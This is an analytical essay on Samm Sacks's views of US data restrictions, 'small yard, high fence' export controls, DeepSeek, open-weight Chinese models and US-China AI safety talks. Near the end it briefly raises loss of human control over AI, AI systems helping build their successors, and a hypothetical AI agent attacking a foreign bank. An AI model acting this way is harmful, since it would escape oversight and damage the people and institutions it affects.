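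Most of the rule took effect 90 days after publication, and some compliance duties followed at 270 days, according to a Department of Justice fact sheet. The law firm White & Case (2026) reports that all of it has been in force since October 6, 2025. In April 2024, Congress had passed a separate law that bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to China and other adversaries. Sacks's remark that an American-owned TikTok could legally sell data to brokers who might send it to China therefore needs updating. TikTok may still be able to sell data to brokers legally, but the brokers generally cannot legally sell covered data on to China.

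The rule is closer to what Adam Klein of the University of Texas proposed at the 2022 hearing. He wanted Congress to prohibit transfers of sensitive data to a list of hostile powers, as MeriTalk reported.

DeBacker defended the narrow approach by comparing Americans' data to a barn with several doors. The rule closes the front door, legal commercial access, while other laws and agencies deal with hacking. This reasonably answers the complaint that China can still steal data it can't buy. He also explained why the department had rejected an exception for people who consent to a transfer. Privacy laws often let individuals decide what happens to their own data, but one person's choice can endanger others, since a sailor who consents may also reveal the movements of a ship.

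His point weakens the case for relying on a privacy law alone. Swire and Sacks called nationwide privacy protection the best way to address data risks, but a law with a broad consent exception would leave a gap that the Justice Department's rule helps to close. But the rule does little to limit how much data American companies collect, so the two measures complement each other. Swire and Sacks did see a likely benefit in the order because it would finally make brokers check who their customers were.

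### China's plans for global standards

Sacks also worries about who will write the world's rules for data. She thinks Beijing wants to shape them, and that Washington makes this easier when it offers no alternative or copies the Chinese approach.

Chinese leaders named data a "factor of production" in April 2020, alongside land, labor, capital and technology. In its 2021 plan for big data, the industry ministry called for more cooperation with foreign companies on technical standards, the specifications that let different companies' products work together. Companies that help write a standard can favor their own technology, and customers in other countries may then depend on it for years. The ministry also encouraged Chinese companies to sell data services in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. In the article that Sacks cited in 2021, Hong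 Yanqing also wanted Chinese companies to control and use more data globally. He wrote that the United States could extend its "arm" because "its enterprises are all over the world".

These documents are good evidence of ambition, but they do not show how far other countries have adopted Chinese rules. Some of the plan is ordinary export promotion.

She urged Washington to build a coalition based on "data free flow with trust", a Japanese idea for letting data move between countries that protect it properly. She argued that without a federal privacy law, the United States would leave Europe and China to set international standards.

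### Washington's turn toward data sovereignty

In late 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American proposals on data flows from e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and supported a pause in digital negotiations with Indo-Pacific countries. In an article that year, Sacks and trade policy analyst Nigel Cory criticized the retreat and argued that China stood to gain. In 2024 Swire and Sacks quoted an Indian think tank that expected the American decision to start "a worldwide reassessment of national e-commerce policies". They also reported that Chinese experts thought the United States was finally accepting digital sovereignty.

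Progressives such as Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had chaired Sacks's 2021 subcommittee hearing, supported the withdrawal because they wanted more freedom to regulate large technology companies at home. Swire and Sacks replied that trade agreements already contain exceptions for national security, so Washington did not need to withdraw in order to restrict sales to China. Their reply answers the security argument for withdrawal better than it answers Warren's argument about regulation.

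They also thought that open data flows could help American intelligence. US agencies can demand data under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, only if a company in the United States possesses or controls it. If foreign customers move to Chinese cloud providers, the agencies lose that access. This is a serious argument in Washington, but it also gives foreign governments a good reason to keep their citizens' data away from American companies. In 2021, Sacks had mentioned Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, so she was aware of this concern.

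The Justice Department says the United States is not becoming more like China. According to Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*, the department argues that American policy lets data leave by default and restricts only particular transactions that threaten national security, while China restricts exports by default. Swire and Sacks drew much the same distinction, but they were more concerned that other governments would use the American rules to justify their own restrictions, regardless of the legal differences.

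Chinese regulators dispute the department's description of their system. An official at the CAC said that its controls cover only personal information and "important data", and that only 27 of the 285 export projects assessed by December 2024 had failed. This low failure rate leaves out companies that never applied because they expected to be refused or could not afford the process.

Sacks told senators in 2021 that American actions would be "a reference and a roadmap for other governments" worried about American companies. Events in Europe partly support her. In November 2026 Germany and Austria called for European owners to take over TikTok's business in the European Union, citing the Chinese state's access to data (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok said the plan had no merit. The demand closely resembles the American law, but both governments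 may have reached it through their own concerns about China. It also targets a Chinese company, and Sacks feared more that governments would use the same reasoning against American ones.

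## What does she say about export controls, Chinese AI models and talks with Beijing?

Sacks's warning about broad data restrictions is part of her older argument that the United States should keep most of its ties with China's technology industry and closely guard a few critical technologies. She made this case most fully in the spring of 2019, when the Trump administration was negotiating a trade deal with Beijing and considering new export controls.

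### A small yard with a high fence

Sacks (2019), in *China Challenges to U.S. Commerce*, recommended a "small yard, high fence" approach to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. The phrase comes from Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, and Sacks and Lorand Laskai had used it in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2018. The yard is the set of technologies vital to national security, which the government protects with export controls, reviews of foreign investment and law enforcement. Sacks wanted officials to use these tools as "scalpels", and she opposed blanket bans, the unwinding of global supply chains and discrimination based on national origin.

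One of her reasons was that American chipmakers spend much of their large profits from China on research, so cutting off those sales could weaken the innovation that Washington wants to protect. She also thought American companies needed Chinese talent, because Chinese start-ups already excelled in computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation. In a live recording the day before the hearing, she said that research and supply chains "don't really map nicely onto political borders" (The China Project's *Samm Sacks on Chinese tech, cybersecurity, and AI*).

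This puts her at odds with supporters of decoupling, but she did not argue for unrestricted trade either. She wanted Beijing to stop pressing foreign companies to disclose source code, to let more commercial data leave the country, and to jail people who steal intellectual property. China had broken a 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial secrets, so she also wanted a system to verify any new promises. She preferred that the United States apply pressure with its allies. In 2009, the United States, Japan and Europe had jointly persuaded China to suspend a rule requiring new computers to include filtering software capable of surveillance.

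The slogan does not settle which technologies belong in the yard. Two months later Sacks (2019), in *Smart Competition*, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee three tests. A technology deserves stricter control if:

- it is essential to military technology, and not simply something that armies use or could use;
- few people understand it outside a small group of experts in the United States or like-minded countries;
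- the United States is truly ahead, and nobody develops the technology except in the United States or in countries with similar export controls.

The last test guards against what she called "designing out". If a foreign company can sell a similar part without a license, manufacturers may drop the American part from their products, and China gets the technology anyway.

She declined to give the House a list of technologies because she thought nobody could know in advance which ones would prove crucial. But when Senator Todd Young asked her in writing for three, she named two candidates, quantum computing and some chipmaking equipment, according to the U.S. Senate hearing record. The equipment included photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. She thought better access to such equipment could help China replace its foreign suppliers. Her reason for restricting it was mainly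 American competitiveness, including in the hardware used to train AI, so it is not clear that the equipment passes her own military test.

Sacks thought AI software would be much harder to control. The same facial recognition program can identify a customer in a shop or a target for a drone, and researchers often publish their code online. She proposed that international standards bodies draw up guidelines for joint AI research with Chinese partners. A university would consider, for example, how widely a technique had spread and whether the Chinese government might take over the project. Her main worry was Xinjiang, where the authorities were using facial recognition to track Uyghurs and might benefit from apparently harmless research on computer vision.

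### Managed interdependence

Sacks uses "managed interdependence", a term she did not invent, in much the same way as CNAS's *Should the U.S. Start a Trade War with China over Tech?* (2018). The paper used it for a policy of changing some practices in investment, education and supply chains while recognizing how much American companies depend on China's hardware industry. Sacks puts more emphasis on the harm that breaking ties would cause.

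She explained the idea most clearly at the May 2019 hearing, when a congressman asked the witnesses whether China was an enemy, an adversary or a competitor. Aaron Friedberg, another witness, called China a rival that hoped to displace the United States as the world's dominant power. Sacks said she would add the word "interconnected" to whichever term the committee chose, because the interdependence "is not going away" (U.S. House of Representatives). She treats the ties between the two countries as something policy has to work with, and the small yard is her way of managing them.

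Friedberg told the same hearing that some decoupling in advanced technology was already under way, mainly because of China's actions, and that the real questions were how far and how fast it would go. By the end of the year Sacks had moved closer to this view. In GZERO Media's *The US and China's Great Decoupling* she called decoupling "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and said there was "no going back". She still thought it had been avoidable and blamed rhetoric on both sides. If there is no going back, managed interdependence can only limit the separation.

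### Huawei and the Entity List

A week after the House hearing, the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US technology. Sacks did not want Huawei in the core of American networks, but she had told the committee that the United States had "no viable alternative" to the company in 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks, and that it was too late to create one.

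For other countries, she described a middle course that Britain was taking at the time. Britain kept Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its network and inspected the company's equipment at a special center. Technical experts disagreed about whether anyone could still separate the core of a 5G network from its edge. Sacks called Huawei "a Rorschach test", because people who see the Communist Party as a threat will see a problem wherever Huawei's equipment is. In July 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027, partly because American sanctions had made the company's chip supply unreliable.

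Sacks was more positive about the Trump administration's October 2019 additions to the list, which were Chinese companies that supplied surveillance technology used in Xinjiang, including facial recognition firms. "I applaud them for taking action", she told GZERO Media, but she found the timing "weird" because trade talks had reached a key moment. She suspected that officials wanted either a bargaining chip or a way to wreck the deal.

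Her three tests would not have justified these listings, since facial recognition was neither scarce nor exclusively American. The tests are for deciding which technologies to control, but Washington can also use the Entity List to punish particular customers. A government could therefore control only a few technologies and still cut off hundreds of companies. The list's growth was already a topic when she spoke at Columbia University that September (Sinica Podcast's *Live from Columbia* (2019)).

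### Chip controls and DeepSeek

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, adopted the slogan "small yard, high fence" for this approach. Sacks appears to have published no detailed assessment of these controls, or of what the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in 2025 meant for them.

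Applying her 2019 tests to AI chips gives a mixed result. Few companies can make the best chips, and the important ones are in the United States or in places that cooperate with it, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. But AI chips are commercial products that armies also use, and she had said that was not enough to justify controls. Someone applying her tests strictly might control the chipmaking equipment but hesitate to control the chips.

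The question became more pressing in December 2024, when DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for only $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, reached the opposite conclusion. Better algorithms had been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so a cheaper model was predictable. DeepSeek had also trained it on the H800, a chip that complied with the 2022 rules but, according to Lin and Heim, matched the performance of the banned H100. The Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month but didn't correct it until October 2023. A faster correction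 might have forced DeepSeek to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. They also noted that DeepSeek's founder called the chip embargo the company's main constraint.

They wanted quicker updates, more staff for the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and a ban on the H20 as well. These changes would make the controls stricter but also broader. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains the risk of broader controls through the history of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. Washington may therefore have to choose between closing every gap and keeping a list that it and its allies can enforce.

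Later evidence favors RAND's view that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. In testimony to the House in January, FDD (2026) quoted the chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who said the gap with the United States "might even be widening". Tencent's chief scientist said the main bottleneck was production capacity, including the advanced equipment and software that China needs to make its own chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

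This supports Sacks's suggestion that Washington restrict chipmaking equipment. Her warning about research budgets looks weaker, because American chips have continued to improve quickly despite years of restricted sales to China. The controls have made computing power scarce in China but have not kept its AI models far behind. Chinese companies released several very strong ones in the summer of 2026.

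### Who benefits from rivalry?

In recent years, Sacks has said more about the politics behind such policies. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, she called it an "open secret" that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She wanted people to ask whose agendas the rivalry serves.

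The article gives some good examples that support her view. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a California AI safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. These groups have an interest in making such claims, but the claims could still be true, and China could be a serious competitor even if companies exaggerate the threat.

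Her remark is also too sweeping. She promoted a federal privacy law partly as a response to China, but Congress never passed it. Mentioning China probably works best for policies that cost powerful American companies little or make them money.

She also thinks talk of a race has effects in China. In the summer of 2025, she was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it is plausible because officials who think they are losing a race have less patience for rules that might slow them down.

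### Kimi K3 and the options for a ban

Sacks returned to the Shanghai conference in July 2026 and discussed it with Paul Triolo on the Sinica Podcast. The episode's summary does not separate her judgments from his, so the views in it may not be hers alone.

That week the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large model that can process about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In Moonshot's own tests, it came close to the leading American models on several coding and agent tasks. The summary called it the fourth arguably frontier-class Chinese model released in a month. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) so that anyone could download and run it.

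The Trump administration was reportedly considering ways to shut such open-weight models out of the American market. The options included putting their makers on the Entity List, issuing an executive order, and using the government's powers over technology supply chains. The summary concluded that none of these tools fit the problem. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List, for example, would limit what Americans may send to the company, but a developer who downloads Kimi K3 is receiving something, and can then run the model on an American server without dealing with Moonshot again.

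In 2019, Sacks told the House that once developers publish code openly, it is "virtually impossible" to control its spread. She was talking about American code reaching China, but it is also hard to keep openly published Chinese models out of the United States. A Chinese model running on an American server need not send its users' data to China, so the usual objection to Chinese apps carries less weight. The models could still have hidden flaws or political bias, and the government could still bar federal agencies and contractors from using them.

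A broad ban would be expensive for American start-ups. According to the summary, about 80 percent of the companies backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly use Chinese open models. The episode also covered how other governments would have more reason to avoid depending on American AI if Washington restricted access to the best American models while Chinese ones remained free to download.

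Beijing may end this argument before Washington does by restricting access to Chinese models itself. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. China has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS sees as a possible shift away from China's support for open weights. People would still have the models they have already downloaded.

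### Xi's speech and the meaning of *anquan*

In 2026, Xi Jinping attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time and gave his most extensive public statement on AI. He credited the United States as the birthplace of AI, supported open source in one line, and called for constant work to "forestall loss of control".

He also announced the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding member states. China offered developing countries regional cooperation centers, an early-warning system and 5,000 places in AI training courses. The podcast's summary recommends "healthy skepticism" about whether China will deliver all this.

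The new organization fits what Sacks told the Senate in 2019, when she said Chinese leaders felt they had been left out when others set the rules for the global internet and were determined not to let that happen again with AI. She pointed to an international AI standards meeting that China had hosted in Beijing the year before. Eight years after that meeting, China has its own organization, though persuading other countries to follow its rules will be harder than founding it was.

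Xi's language on safety is hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who hears that China wants to discuss AI *anquan* may think of preventing accidents or stopping a model from helping someone build a weapon. A Chinese official may also mean protecting the state from foreign technology or from unwelcome political content, which China's AI rules already restrict.

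Sacks had treated the same ambiguity as a trade problem. In her Senate testimony, she said Chinese regulators could favor local products as "secure and controllable", a phrase built on *anquan*, simply because they were local. By 2026, according to the podcast's summary, Chinese specialists had shifted their focus from bias and deepfakes to chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control. These concerns overlap much more with American ones, but negotiators would still need to specify which dangers they mean.

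### The case for talking

Sacks told the Senate in 2019 that working with China on rules for AI ethics and safety was in the American interest. She emphasized what the United States would learn and warned of "losing visibility and insight" into Chinese work. Later that year she said it would be dangerous if the world's best researchers could not talk to each other about technologies that had no agreed safety rules. She had recently taken part in a Track II dialogue between the Berkeley and Peking University law schools that covered topics including algorithmic bias and people's right to contest AI decisions.

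Former American officials still argue that talks give the United States visibility into China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who called talks "self-preservation". In her view, they show Americans where China is succeeding, failing and vulnerable.

The skeptics can point to the two governments' first AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024. Singer (2026) says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The meeting achieved little. It also weakens the argument about visibility, because American experts can't learn much about Chinese AI from diplomats who don't build it.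 Unofficial talks may work better for this, since the organizers can invite engineers.

Skeptics also worry that Beijing would demand chips in return for safety promises that it might not keep. Sacks's own evidence supports this worry, since she demands verification because the 2015 agreement on hacking was broken. Singer supports dialogue but rejects any "chips for safety" deal. He would limit the talks to extreme risks, starting with how to test models, and neither side would reveal its specific methods for extracting dangerous information from them.

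He thinks conditions have improved since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Sacks's general case for dialogue is stronger when both sides have technical work to compare. Narrow talks on testing also seem worth trying because they require little trust between the two governments.

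### The dialogue since the Beijing summit

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of official talks on AI safety, but by July they had announced few details. On Sinica that month, Sacks and Triolo discussed the first session, which they expected in September. According to the episode's summary, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, topped China's list of grievances. The summary described the talks as possibly a "last, best chance", because AI systems might soon help build their own successors.

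Hendrix (2026) reported in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi planned to meet again in late September. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Jeffrey Prescott later complained that Trump had a chance to address AI safety with Xi and "threw Xi a party instead".

When Brookings held an event on the subject on November 23, the governments were "moving forward" with the formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents (Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)). The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent in one country attacked a bank in the other and officials had to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Neither government appears to have announced any shared safety tests.
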